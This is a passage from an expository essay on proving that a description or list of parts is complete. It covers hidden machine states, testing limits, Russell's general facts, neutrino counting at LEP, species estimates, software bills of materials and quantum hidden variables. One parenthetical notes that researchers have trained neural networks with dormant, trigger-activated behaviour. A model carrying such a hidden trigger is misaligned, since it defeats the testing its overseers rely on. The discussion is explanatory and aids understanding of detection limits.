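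*n*² × *p*^(*m* − *n* + 1),

as *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines* (2021) reports. For a specification with ten states and two inputs, the limit grows like this:

| States the device may have | Most tests needed | Time at 1,000 tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 0.2 seconds |
| 12 | 800 | 0.8 seconds |
| 20 | 204,800 | 3.4 minutes |
| 40 | about 215 billion | 6.8 years |

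Researchers have found ways to run fewer tests than this, but *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) describes the step that causes the exponential growth as unavoidable.

Vaandrager and Melse point out that each additional yes-or-no variable in a device can double its number of states. If a programmer forgets to mention one such variable, a device thought to have ten states may have 20, which uses up an allowance of ten extra states. If he forgets two, it may have 40, and a tester who wants to allow for that could need nearly seven years. Vaandrager and Melse think that someone testing a black box usually has no sensible reason to assume that *m* is small.

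They propose a different assumption, that every state of the device lies within *k* inputs of one the tester knows how to reach. The number of states in such a device can grow exponentially with *k*. They prove that some established methods, including Vasilevskii and Chow's, already catch every fault in this larger class when the tester sets them to allow for *k* extra states. The imitation lamp, started in off 1, can reach seven states, five more than an ordinary lamp has, but all of them lie within two inputs of off 1 or of the state after one press. A tester who counted states would allow for five extra ones and might need 256 tests. If she allowed for two instead, she would catch the imitation with at most 32.

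The new assumption seems more reasonable for ordinary mistakes, which tend to show up soon after someone does something slightly unusual, but it still excludes some devices. Moore described machines that work like combination locks, in which one long sequence of inputs leads to a state that no other sequence of that length reaches. A tester who assumes that every state is within three inputs of a familiar one will miss the state that a six-digit code unlocks, and her results will not show that her assumption was wrong.

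### Dormant, unreachable and duplicate parts

The counter in the imitation lamp escapes notice because it has not yet done anything visible. Such a part is *dormant*. James Culbertson, writing in the same 1956 volume as Moore, imagined a robot that shows no German until it hears one particular word. An examiner could talk to it in English for a year and reasonably report that it has no German. (Researchers have since trained neural networks with dormant behaviour of this kind.)

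If the examiner suspected the trick, she could read a dictionary to the system. A hundred thousand words at five seconds each would take her about six days. If the trigger were a pair of words, trying all the pairs would take her more than 3,000 years. Either search would end, but she would know this only because someone had told her how long the trigger was.

A part may also be *unreachable*. Suppose a lamp has a third state in which it flashes, but no sequence of presses and waits leads to that state from off or on. Someone who receives the lamp switched off will never see it flash, however often she presses the button. For several of his results, Moore ruled this out by considering only *strongly connected* machines, in which some sequence of inputs leads from any state to any other. An experimenter can also make a part unreachable. If the first press of a button burns out one of two fuses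 in a box, she can no longer test whatever that fuse supplied, although she could try again with a second, unused box.

Finally, a part may be a *duplicate*. A lamp might have two off states that it uses alternately. It is dark in both, and a press lights it from either. The two states are *indistinguishable*, meaning that no permitted experiment can tell them apart. Moore proved that all the machines that behave like a given strongly connected machine share a single smallest version, which has no duplicates. An experimenter can at best identify that smallest version, so she cannot tell how many duplicate states the actual machine has.

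Duplicate parts can matter even when they make no difference to the behaviour an observer can test. An electrician might run two wires side by side so that the second carries the current if the first breaks. While both are intact, someone using the switch can't tell whether there are two wires or one. Breaking a wire would reveal the difference, but the switch gives them no way to do that.

A limit on size can help with dormant, unreachable and duplicate parts, while longer experiments help only with dormant ones. If the experimenter knows that a lamp has at most two states, and has seen it both dark and lit, it cannot have another state that she is unable to reach or that copies one she has seen. If she knows only that it has at most eight, and it behaves like an ordinary lamp, it could have six more states of either kind. She knows her list of states is complete when the minimum she has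 proved from the lamp's behaviour equals a maximum she has learned in some other way.

### A variable that grows unseen

Not every system moves in steps. In the early 1960s the engineer Rudolf Kalman worked out which parts of a continuously changing system an experimenter can affect through its inputs and detect through its outputs. Here is a system with two variables, *x* and *h*. The input is *u*, the output is *y*, and a prime marks a rate of change:

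*x*′ = −*x* + *u*

*h*′ = *h* + *u*

*y* = *x*

The experimenter chooses *u* and sees only *y*. Since *y* equals *x*, and *h* does not appear in the equation for *x*, she would see the same output without the second line, whatever input she chose and however long she watched.

Meanwhile *h* may be growing enormously. If both variables start at zero and *u* is held at 1 for one second, *x* reaches about 0.63 and *h* about 1.72. Once *u* returns to zero, *x* shrinks towards zero, while *h* grows at a rate equal to its own size. Ten seconds later *h* is about 37,800, but *x* is about 0.00003, so the system looks settled on her screen.

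In a real device, *h* might be the temperature of some component, which could not rise forever. Eventually something would melt, the equations would no longer hold, and the output might change. The hidden variable would then turn out to have been dormant, and she would have had no warning of this from *y*.

Kalman showed that one can rewrite any system of linear equations with constant coefficients so that its variables fall into at most four groups, according to whether they respond to the input and whether they affect the output. If the system starts at rest, the relation between input and output depends only on the variables that do both. In the example, *x* does both, while *h* responds to the input but does not affect the output.

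The opposite case arises if the second line becomes *h*′ = *h* and the third becomes *y* = *x* + *h*. Then *h* affects the output, but no input can change it. If *h* starts at exactly zero, it stays there, and all her experiments will agree with a system that contains only *x*. If a knock on the casing then moves *h* to 0.001, it will grow to 22 in ten seconds and dominate the output.

An engineer can deal with the first system by attaching a sensor to *h*, which gives her another output. But she needs a reason to think *h* exists before she can decide where to attach the sensor.

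### Physical limits and simple explanations

Physics may supply the limit on size that Moore's experimenter lacks, but that limit is too large to make the experiment practical. Jacob Bekenstein argued in 1981 that a region of given size and energy can hold only a finite amount of information. For a one-kilogram box with a radius of ten centimetres, his limit is about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. If he was right, the box has finitely many states, Theorem 7 applies to it, and a long enough experiment would settle the matter. But the box could have as many as 2 raised to the power 2.6 × 10⁴² states, and the theorem's guarantee requires up to about twice that many steps.

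Even a much smaller memory would have too many states to check them all. According to Fields, recording one bit at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A counter made of 300 two-position switches can count to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. An experimenter who recorded one bit at every count would need about 6 × 10⁶⁹ joules, comparable to the energy equivalent of all the ordinary matter in the observable universe. Fields therefore says that an observer with unlimited energy could complete the table of a finite box, but that real observers have only finite records.

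Although a counter that acts after 10⁹⁰ presses is no danger to anyone, someone could set the same 300 switches to act after any smaller number of presses, including one more than the experimenter has tried.

A more promising reply is that she should prefer the simpler hypothesis. An ordinary lamp would explain her three readings, and so would a lamp with a counter that happens to be set just beyond the end of her experiment, but she should find the ordinary lamp much more believable. Fields agrees that scientists may adopt the simpler model and design experiments around it, and denies only that their observations entitle them to call it complete.

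Suppose she puts numbers on this preference. She thinks there is a 1% chance that the lamp contains a counter, and that if it does, the counter is equally likely to be set to any number of presses from 1 to 1,000. After 500 ordinary presses, the chance of a counter falls to about 0.5%, and after 1,000 it is zero. The presses rule out a counter only because she assumed from the start that it could not be set above 1,000. If she had allowed for settings up to a million, 500 presses would have lowered the chance only from 1% to 0.9995%.

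Her preference may still be justified, because she knows a good deal about lamps, and people who make bedside lamps have little reason to put counters in them. This is a good reply to anyone who takes Moore's theorem as grounds for doubting everything. But it depends on her knowledge of lamps and their makers, and she would have much less relevant knowledge if the box had fallen from a flying saucer, as in Ashby's example.

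### Passing a thousand tests

Testers often have to make do with a large number of successful trials. If *N* random, independent trials produce no failures, then the failure rate is below about 3/*N* at 95% confidence, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the chance of failure on each trial is *p*, the chance of *N* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*N*. This equals 5% when *N* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *Np* is about 3.

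After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 0.3%. If the rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures in that many trials would have been less than 5%. As with the prover who might have been bluffing, this does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.3%.

More trials lower the upper limit on the failure rate but never bring it to zero. A device that fails once in 1,000 uses on average still has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 trials. A manufacturer who stops testing at a limit of 0.3% could face up to 3,000 failures in a million uses by customers, even if his statistics are correct. That may be good enough for a bedside lamp, but not for a part that could cause a catastrophe the first time it acted.

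The rule also requires the trials to be independent, and a hidden part can prevent this. Suppose a lamp has a counter that trips on the 1,001st press. Each press moves the counter and so changes what a later press will do, yet the lamp is certain to pass the first 1,000 trials. A tester could avoid this particular problem by testing many lamps for as long as their owners will use them, if she knows how long that is.

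Random trials don't help much either if they differ from the eventual use. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls only then. On the road, the cars gave off up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests of the same kind would only have produced more clean results. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust while they drove.

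Culbertson's robot combines both difficulties. If its trigger is one of 100,000 words and the examiner tests 1,000 at random, she has a 99% chance of missing it. She may then correctly report that a random word is unlikely to make the robot speak German, even though someone who knows the trigger can make it do so every time.

### Fields's wider reading of the theorem

Fields applies Moore's theorem about unknown machines to observation in general. A physicist can treat any finite record of distinct readings, such as the positions of a planet, as part of the run of some machine. By Moore's theorem, larger machines could have produced the same record. Fields concludes that a finite series of observations can show that a physical system has certain ways of varying, but never that it has no others.

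That conclusion follows if the observer has only the record. Theorem 7 still applies to physicists, and a physicist who had an independent limit on the number of states would be in a better position than Moore's experimenter.

Fields then argues that if the observable world contains a black box, the whole observable world is one. He calls this the no-boundary theorem. To prove it, he supposes that the world contains a black box but is not one itself. Then, he says, something observable must be *separable* from the box, meaning that the box's states do not depend on it at all. But knowing this would require knowing more about the box than finite observation can reveal, which contradicts the definition of a black box.

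Fields acknowledges that the proof would fail if we could assume in advance that systems are separate from their surroundings. Engineers routinely make that assumption. An engineer examining a captured device takes it for granted that the device's behaviour does not depend on his heartbeat or the phases of the Moon, and Fields is right that finite observation alone could never confirm this.

But the proof moves from "the box is separable from something" to "somebody knows that it is". A device may be independent of the Moon even if nobody can establish that. The proof therefore shows only that observers cannot prove where a black box ends, not Fields's conclusion that a black box cannot be bounded.

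Fields similarly argues that three well-known theorems in quantum theory restrict inferences that Moore's theorem had already blocked. Under one of them, the no-cloning theorem, no physical process can make an exact copy of an arbitrary unknown quantum state. Fields argues that, by Moore's theorem, nobody could confirm by observation that one state was a copy of another. He grants that this does not forbid the copying itself, which is a large difference. For example, a factory can make two calculators that will always agree, even though no finite test can prove that they will.

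Another is Bell's theorem, which sets a numerical limit on how closely results at two distant places can match if each depends only on nearby conditions. Experimenters have found quantum systems that exceed the limit. Fields thinks that observers of a black box should expect to see the limit exceeded, because they can never establish that the two places are independent. But being unable to rule out a connection is not a reason to expect one. Two of Moore's machines in separate rooms, each following its own table and unable to signal the other, would stay within Bell's limit even though Moore's theorem would be true of both.

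## Supporting the claim that a list of parts is complete

Moore's experimenter could prove that a lamp had no further states only if someone else told her the maximum number it could have. Even if she had opened the lamp, she would still have needed outside information of this kind. For example, a mechanic who has taken an engine apart and laid out every piece needs something besides the pieces to know that there are no more.

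### "And that is all"

In *The Philosophy of Logical Atomism*, a series of lectures from 1918, Bertrand Russell considered someone counting the people in the lecture room. Suppose she counts Ann, Bob and Carol, and sees that each of them is wearing a coat. It does not follow that everyone in the room is wearing a coat, because there may be somebody under a table. She needs another premise:

∀x (Rx → (x = Ann or x = Bob or x = Carol)),

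where Rx means "x is in the room". This premise is a general statement, just like the conclusion she wants to draw from it. She could not replace it with more statements about Ann, Bob and Carol. If Dave has been under a table all along, everything she has recorded about the other three is still true, and her only mistake is to think that they are all.

Russell concluded that if people have any general knowledge, they cannot have inferred all of it from particular cases. He thought that a census-taker assumes, with some qualifications, that "what you do not see is not there", and that nobody could prove this by observation because they would have to perceive something unperceived. But census offices can test their methods by running a second survey and checking how many of the people in it the census missed. This is good evidence about people whom at least one of the surveys can find, but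 not about people who hide from both.

Russell also held that the world contains more than *atomic* facts, which are simple facts such as that a particular thing has a particular property. He thought it a further fact that those are all the atomic facts there are. He called such facts *general facts* and admitted that he did not know how to analyse them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell’s Logical Atomism* reports that he at times held that every other truth follows from the atomic truths together with the fact that they are all the atomic truths there are.

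The philosopher David Armstrong (2009) took up Russell's idea in *General truths* and gave these facts a definite structure. A *totality fact* consists of some things, a property, and a relation that holds between them when the things are all the ones that have the property. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthmakers* (2013), China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States together stand in this relation to the property of being a permanent member of the UN Security Council. That single fact makes it true that there is no sixth permanent member, and that neither India nor Brazil is one. Armstrong therefore did not need a separate negative fact for each country left out.

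Critics replied that a totality fact is itself negative, because it is the fact that there is nothing more. Armstrong agreed that it involves negation, but he thought one such fact was better than countless other negative facts. His defenders add that totality facts make a difference to what happens. For example, a current of 100 milliamperes and no more may burn a man, where a larger current would have killed him. Raimondi (2023), in *Something Negative about Totality Facts*, answers that ordinary absences make a difference in the same sense, because a plant may die for lack of water. By this test, we must either accept both totality facts and other negative facts or reject both.

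The totality fact also leads to a regress. If it is one more fact, a list of all the facts that leaves it out is incomplete. Adding it produces a longer list, which needs a totality fact of its own, and so on without end. Armstrong replied that the later totality facts follow automatically from the first and so add nothing to what exists, but it is not obvious why something that follows automatically should not count as one more thing. The regress does not arise for the surveyor, because the fact that she has listed every room is not a room and so does not belong on her list.

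Other philosophers think no extra fact is needed. D. H. Mellor held that a negative statement is true simply because nothing exists to make the corresponding positive one true. David Lewis thought that general statements are true when they have no counterexamples. Suppose a man puts five coins in an empty pocket and stops. On this view, "There are only five coins in his pocket" is true because he did not add another, and no further fact that these are all the coins is needed.

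C. B. Martin objected that the lack of a counterexample is itself negative, so it cannot explain why negative statements need nothing to make them true. Lewis answered that "there is a cat" is true because there is a cat. He said this is no explanation either, but there is nothing wrong with it. Lewis also found totality facts mysterious, because such a fact would somehow have to prevent other, separate things from existing.

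Lewis's view seems simpler, and *General and Particular* (2013) argues that even philosophers who believe in facts should do without general ones. But this dispute is about what makes "that is all" true, not how anyone could know it. Lewis would agree with Armstrong that a person can know that five countries are permanent members without knowing whether there is a sixth. She can settle the question from the UN Charter, as the chess player could from the rules of chess, but someone investigating a house or a wood needs other support.

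### Counting neutrinos at CERN

The surveyor supported her list of rooms in the second house by showing that their measurements added up to the outside measurement. Physicists have done the same, much more precisely, with a particle called the Z boson.

Between 1989 and 2000, the Large Electron–Positron collider (LEP) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, collided electrons with their antiparticles, positrons. Some collisions produced a Z boson, which decays almost at once. It can decay into quarks, which detectors register as sprays of particles called hadrons, or into one of the three known charged leptons (the electron, the muon and the tau) together with its antiparticle. It can also decay into a neutrino and an antineutrino, which pass through the detector without leaving a trace.

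Physicists express how readily the Z decays in each way as a *width*, and these widths add up to a total width. The name comes from a graph of how often collisions produce a Z at different energies. The graph peaks near 91 gigaelectronvolts (GeV), and the faster the Z decays, the wider the peak. Invisible decays widen the peak just as visible ones do. Physicists can therefore measure the total width, subtract the widths of the visible decays, and find the combined width of the invisible ones.

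Janot and Jadach (2019), in *Improved Bhabha cross section at LEP*, give the formula that the LEP physicists used. With simpler symbols, it is

*N* × *r* = √(12π*R* / (*m*²σ)) − *R* − 3 − δ.

Everything here is in units of the width for one charged lepton. *N* is the number of kinds of neutrino, and *r* is the width that theory predicts for each. *R* is the width for hadrons, *m* is the mass of the Z, and σ measures how often collisions at the peak produce hadrons. The square root is the total width. The 3 stands for the three charged leptons, and δ, about −0.002, corrects for the tau's mass. The LEP measurements give roughly these figures:

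| Item | Width |
|---|---|
| Total | 29.71 |
| Hadrons | 20.77 |
| Three charged leptons | 3.00 |
| Remainder | 5.94 |
| Predicted for each kind of neutrino | 1.99 |

The remainder is almost exactly three times the width for one kind of neutrino. In 2006, *Precision Electroweak Measurements on the Z Resonance* reported the LEP experiments' official value, *N* = 2.9840 ± 0.0082. A fourth kind of neutrino would have added 1.99 to the remainder, which had an uncertainty of only 0.016.

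The value was still slightly low, by almost two standard deviations. A discrepancy of that size is not alarming, but it lasted about 20 years before physicists traced it to the way they had counted collisions. They needed the number of collisions to calculate σ, and estimated it by counting the electrons and positrons that glanced off one another at small angles and comparing the count with the rate predicted by theory.

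This estimate had two small errors. Physicists discovered that forces between the beams had disturbed the particles they were counting, which made the estimate almost 0.1% too low. Janot and Jadach then recalculated the predicted rate and found that it had been about 0.048% too high, which had also made the estimate too low. Underestimating the number of collisions made σ too large and *N* too small. The original figure for *N* was 2.9846 before rounding. It rose to 2.9856 with an updated value of *r*, to 2.9893 with the new predicted rate, and to 2.9963 ± 0.0074 with the correction for the beams. This is half a standard deviation below 3.

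The mistake happened to make the remainder look too small. A 0.1% mistake in the other direction would have left a small excess unexplained, and somebody might well have proposed a faint new particle to account for it.

*Precision Physics at LEP* (2017) describes the result as a count of light neutrinos that interact with the Z, so there could still be more than three kinds of neutrino. A Z cannot decay into a pair of particles whose combined mass is greater than its own, so it would never produce a neutrino heavier than about 45.6 GeV, or about 49 times the mass of a proton. Physicists have also proposed *sterile* neutrinos, which would not interact with the Z. Any number of these could exist without changing LEP's count, as could any form of dark matter that does not interact with the Z.

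A light particle that interacts very weakly with the Z could also have escaped notice. Two standard deviations above the corrected value is 3.011, so such a particle could contribute about a hundredth as much as a neutrino does to the invisible decays. The subtraction also does not identify what makes up the remainder. The formula assumes that the three charged leptons behave alike apart from their masses, and that only ordinary neutrinos contribute to the invisible decays. If one of the known neutrinos interacted less strongly than theory predicts, an unknown particle could make up the difference.

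So the account rules out another part only if that part must take up some minimum share. LEP's physicists could exclude a fourth ordinary light neutrino because the theory fixes its share at 1.99. The surveyor's errors come to 10 centimetres at most, so she can likewise exclude another room if she knows that nobody builds rooms less than a metre wide. In both cases, the minimum comes from what they know about neutrinos or builders, not from the subtraction.

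### Estimating what a sample has missed

Often there is no total to subtract from. A naturalist who wants to list the moth species in a wood can only keep catching moths. Suppose she has caught 100 moths of 20 species. Eight species have turned up once, four twice, and the other eight account for the remaining 84 moths.

She can estimate the chance that the next moth will belong to a species she has not caught. Alan Turing devised the method while breaking codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The *Good–Turing* estimate is the number of species seen exactly once, *f*₁, divided by the number of observations, *n*:

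*f*₁/*n* = 8/100 = 0.08.

If the 100 moths are shuffled, the last one has an 8% chance of belonging to a species not found among the other 99, because eight of the moths are the only members of their species in the sample. The next moth to arrive at the trap has about the same chance of belonging to a new species.

The 8% could belong to a few unseen species or to a great many. In 1984 the statistician Anne Chao found a way to estimate the smallest number there could be. Her formula, which ecologists call *Chao1*, also uses *f*₂, the number of species seen exactly twice:

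*f*₁² / (2*f*₂) = 8² / (2 × 4) = 8.

The wood therefore has at least about 28 species, of which the naturalist has seen 20.

The formula is easiest to understand if all the rare species are equally common, with an average of λ moths of each in a sample of this size. The numbers of species seen zero times, once and twice should then be in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2, by the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur. The naturalist has seen eight species once and four twice, so λ is 1. The number of species she has missed should therefore equal the number she has seen once, which is eight.

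In reality, some rare species are rarer than others. The rarest are the most likely to be missing from the sample, so they add more to the number of unseen species, *f*₀, than to *f*₁ or *f*₂. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, *f*₁² is at most 2*f*₀*f*₂ when all three are long-run averages. Rearranging this gives Chao's formula as a lower bound, though a particular sample may still give too high a figure by chance.

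No formula gives her an upper bound from the same counts. The wood might contain a thousand more species, each making up one moth in 100,000. Together they would add only about one moth to a sample of 100, so her counts would look much the same with or without them. If she knew that every species made up at least 1% of the moths, she could conclude that at most about eight species share the missing 8%. But, like the physicists, she would have to learn that minimum share from somewhere else.

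Both estimates also depend on random sampling. The shuffling argument works only if any of the moths could equally well have come last. Suppose the naturalist uses a light trap, which attracts some night-flying moths and no day-flying ones. If she runs it until every species on her list has turned up a dozen times, *f*₁ is zero and so is her estimate of the chance of something new. That may be right for moths that come to the trap, but it doesn't cover day-flying ones. A collector who throws away duplicates and ends up with 20 moths of 20 species makes the opposite mistake, because the Good–Turing formula then gives a 100% chance that the next moth will be new.

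A hidden part of a machine may be missed because of how people test for it rather than because it is rare, just as trapping at night misses day-flying moths. Software engineers have used these formulas to estimate how much they would gain from testing a program with more random inputs, counting each distinct route through the program as a species. But the estimate can be accurate for random inputs and still miss behaviour that needs a particular trigger, as with Culbertson's German-speaking robot.

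### Software bills of materials

The maker of a product may already know its parts, so a customer can ask for a list. A *software bill of materials* (SBOM) lists the components in a program. Programmers build on components that other people wrote, and those contain components of their own. In December 2021, a serious flaw became public in Log4j, a free component that records what a program is doing. Many firms could not tell whether they were using Log4j, because it was inside products they had bought.

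The US government had published its first minimum standard for these lists that July. It required only the top level of components, with enough detail to trace the rest. FOSSA, a company that sells tools for managing components, says in its post *CISA Releases 2026 Minimum SBOM Elements* that the standard also required anyone who did not list every component to declare "known unknowns". Without that declaration, a blank beneath a component could mean either that it contains no others or that the list's author could not find out.

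An author declares an unknown when she knows, or at least suspects, that a component contains others she cannot name. She can only declare gaps she knows about, so if a component has never occurred to her, she will leave it out without marking a gap, much as the physician could not name the drug she was unaware of.

The government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, has since revised the standard. Its draft for comment, *Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2025), distinguished missing information from information that an author had deliberately removed, according to The National CIO Review's *CISA 2025 SBOM Draft Reflects Growth in Software Transparency*. The final version, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), came out on 29 July with the backing of agencies from more than a dozen other countries. It drops the term "known unknowns" but keeps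 this distinction. If a required detail is missing, the author should state whether she does not know it or is withholding it.

The new version also asks for every component at every depth. CISA wants a customer who hears of a new flaw to be able to conclude that she is safe if the faulty component is not on her list. This again relies on Russell's assumption about the census, that the list is complete. Otherwise, a component missing from the list could still be in the program.

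However, CISA treats checking completeness as outside the scope of its guidance. It suggests only that customers might use tools that search a finished program for unlisted components. It also asks authors to sign their lists digitally, which shows who signed a list and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the list is complete.

Even a conscientious author can leave parts off the list. A programmer who copies code from someone else's program has in effect added a component, but may leave no record of it for the author's tools to find. Authors may also omit files that do not contain code. CISA acknowledges that its minimum elements may not capture every component of AI software.

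### Checking a declaration

Programmers write *source code*, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into *machine code*, which computers run. Customers usually receive only the machine code. Even if a firm published all its source code with a flawless list of components, its customers still could not see whether the machine code contained anything else.

A *reproducible build* lets them check. The firm ensures that the same source code, compiled with the same tools and settings, always produces identical machine code. This takes some care because compilers may, for example, insert the date. Anyone can then compile the published source code and compare the result with the product, byte by byte. Any difference means that either the firm has not declared everything that went into the product or somebody has made a mistake.

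This comparison has no margin of error, unlike the surveyor's tape, so a small part can't be missed by falling within one. But everyone who repeats the build uses the same compiler. In a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the computer scientist Ken Thompson warned that a compiler could add behaviour that appears in nobody's source code. Every rebuild would then contain the same addition, so they would all match.

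Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a way to check the compiler itself. A compiler is also a program with source code, and its makers often compile it with an earlier copy of itself. In the simplest case, the original compiler reproduces its own machine code exactly when it compiles its own source code. An investigator then does the following:

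1. She compiles the compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler. This gives her a new copy of the compiler. Its machine code will differ from the original's, because the second compiler translates in its own way, but it should do the same job.
2. She uses the new copy to compile the same source code again.
3. She compares the result with the original compiler's machine code.

The original and the new copy are translations of the same source code, so they should produce identical output from identical input. Since the original turns this source code into its own machine code, the new copy should produce that same machine code. If the original contains a hidden addition, the new copy will lack it, and the comparison will show a difference.

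Wheeler formally proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, one of them deliberately corrupted. The second compiler can have faults, but the investigator has to assume that it translates this source code correctly and does not contain a matching hidden addition. If she doubts that, she can repeat the test with a third compiler, which an attacker would also have needed to corrupt. She also relies on the computer she is using and the program that makes the comparison.

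If the machine codes match, she knows that the compiler contains nothing that its source code does not account for. Someone still has to read the source code and everything published with it. In March 2024 the engineer Andres Freund noticed that logging in to a computer was taking about half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, a widely used component for compressing files, in which somebody had disguised malicious code as test data. Anyone who compiled the published release would have reproduced the malicious code. An SBOM that gave the component's correct name and version would still have been a complete list of components, because the malicious code was hidden inside one of them.

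## Proofs of completeness in quantum theory

Since the 1930s, physicists have argued over whether quantum theory's description of a photon, the smallest unit of light, leaves something out. They have nothing to check the description against, whereas a customer can compare a program with its source code. This is probably the most closely studied dispute about whether a description is complete. Several physicists have claimed to prove that nothing is missing, which the naturalist could not do for her list of moths.

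### What a quantum state predicts

A polarising filter passes light that vibrates in one direction and blocks light that vibrates at right angles to it. A single photon either passes or does not. Its *quantum state*, or wave function, gives the probability of each result for every possible measurement on it. If the photon's polarisation is at an angle *d* to the filter, the probability of its passing is cos² *d*, which is one half at 45°. If a physicist sends 1,000 photons in the same state at a filter set at 45° to their polarisation, about 500 will pass, and nothing in the state shows which.

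A *hidden variable* would be a further fact about each photon that changed these odds. An insurer who knows only that 1,000 men are sixty years old gives them all the same chance of dying within the year. A doctor who examines them can sort them into groups with higher and lower chances, which average out to the insurer's figure. Likewise, the probability of passing given the hidden variable λ must average out to the quantum probability. If the probability given λ is the same for every λ, the hidden variable is *trivial*, because knowing it would not help anyone predict anything.

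Physicists often take the quantum state to be a full description of a system. Laudisa (2013), in *Against the No-Go Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics*, points out that this completeness is a postulate of quantum theory and cannot be proved within it.

### The argument of Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen

Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen (1935), in *Can Quantum-Mechanical Description of Physical Reality Be Considered Complete?*, argued that the quantum-mechanical description is incomplete. They required that in any complete theory "every element of the physical reality must have a counterpart in the physical theory". To identify such elements, they held that if we can predict the value of a quantity with certainty, without disturbing the system in any way, then an element of reality corresponds to that quantity.

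Their example is a pair of particles that have interacted and flown apart, so that both their positions and their momenta (mass times velocity) are linked. The argument then runs as follows:

1. By measuring the position of the first particle, a physicist can predict the position of the second with certainty. By measuring the momentum of the first instead, she can predict the momentum of the second.
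2. The second particle is far away, so neither measurement disturbs it.
3. By the criterion of reality, the second particle has both a real position and a real momentum.
4. No quantum state gives exact values for both.
5. By the condition for completeness, quantum theory is incomplete.

The experimenter cannot make both measurements on the first particle, so one might argue that the second has only whichever property she can actually predict. Einstein and his colleagues replied that what is real about the second particle would then depend on which measurement she chose to make on the first, and they thought no reasonable definition of reality could allow this.

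Niels Bohr (1935), in a reply with the same title, found an "essential ambiguity" in the criterion of reality. He agreed that the measurement does not push the distant particle, but held that it affects the conditions that determine what anyone can predict about the particle. He was in effect rejecting step 2, so the argument shows that quantum theory is incomplete only if we grant that distant measurements leave a particle as it was. Like the accountant who had not found her thief, Einstein and his colleagues made an existence claim without a witness, concluding that something was missing without proposing what it was.

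### Von Neumann's proof and Bohm's counterexample

Three years earlier, the mathematician John von Neumann had published a proof of quantum theory's completeness. Hermens (2020), in *Completely real?*, explains that Einstein and von Neumann meant different things by completeness. Einstein wanted a theory that describes everything real. Von Neumann asked whether anyone could sort systems in the same quantum state into groups with different odds for measurement results.

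His proof is easiest to follow for an electron's spin. A physicist can measure the spin along any direction, and in suitable units the result is always +1 or −1. Call the result X for a horizontal direction, Z for a vertical one, and D for the diagonal halfway between. In every quantum state, the averages obey the rule

average of D = (average of X + average of Z) / √2.

Von Neumann assumed that the same rule holds within any group a hidden variable picks out. If the hidden variable fixes all three results, every electron in a group has the same X, the same Z and the same D, so the averages are those values. But if X and Z are each +1 or −1, the right-hand side is 0, √2 or −√2, and D is never any of these. So no hidden variable can fix all the results.

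In 1935 the philosopher and mathematician Grete Hermann found the flaw in von Neumann's proof. The rule would be obvious if physicists could measure D by measuring X and Z together and adding the results, but they can't. They have to turn the magnet to a third angle, and the result there need not have any simple relation to what they would have found at the other two. The averages obey the rule in every quantum state, but assuming that the hidden groups also obey it means assuming that they behave like quantum states, which is what von Neumann had set out to prove.

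Few people noticed Hermann's objection to von Neumann's proof. The physicist John Bell made the same objection in 1966, and *On the Completeness of Quantum Mechanics* (Ghirardi and Romano, 2013) reports that he considered the proof circular. Some historians now defend von Neumann, arguing that he claimed less than his readers thought.

In 1952 the physicist David Bohm published a counterexample, a theory that developed an idea of Louis de Broglie's. In this theory, an electron always has an exact position, and the quantum state acts as a wave that steers the electron. Someone who knew the wave and the starting positions of all the particles could calculate the result of every measurement. If the starting positions have the spread that quantum theory predicts, so do the results. Von Neumann's rule fails within a group of electrons that share the same starting position, but holds when we average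 over all the positions.

Bell also devised a much simpler model for a single particle. In outline, each photon carries a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and passes a filter if its number is below the quantum probability of passing. At a 45° filter, for example, photons with numbers below 0.5 pass. Even if photons don't actually carry such numbers, the model reproduces the quantum odds for one measurement on one photon, so those odds alone cannot rule out hidden variables.

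### Bell's theorem

In Bohm's theory, if two particles have interacted, turning a magnet near one can instantly change how the other moves, however far away it is. Einstein would have disliked this. In 1964 Bell proved that no local hidden-variable theory, meaning one without such instant influences, can match all the predictions of quantum theory. John Clauser and three colleagues published the simplest version of his result in 1969.

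Suppose that a source sends out pairs of photons, one to the left and one to the right. Each side has a filter with two settings, 0° and 45° on the left and 22.5° and 67.5° on the right. Write +1 if a photon passes and −1 if it does not. If every photon carries a fixed answer for each setting on its own side, let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the left-hand photon's answers, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ the right-hand photon's. Now consider

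*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ − *a*₁*b*₂ = *b*₁(*a*₁ + *a*₂) + *b*₂(*a*₂ − *a*₁).

If *a*₁ and *a*₂ are equal, the second bracket is 0 and the first is 2 or −2. If they differ, the first bracket is 0 and the second is 2 or −2. The total is therefore 2 or −2 for every pair, so its average, S, cannot be more than 2.

Quantum theory allows pairs in an *entangled* state, in which each photon by itself has an even chance at any filter but the two results match with probability cos² *d*, where *d* is the angle between the filters. The average product of the results is the chance that they match minus the chance that they differ, which is cos 2*d*:

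| Left filter | Right filter | Angle between them | Average product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 22.5° | 22.5° | 0.707 |
| 45° | 22.5° | 22.5° | 0.707 |
| 45° | 67.5° | 22.5° | 0.707 |
| 0° | 67.5° | 67.5° | −0.707 |

Adding the first three and subtracting the last gives S = 2√2, or about 2.83.

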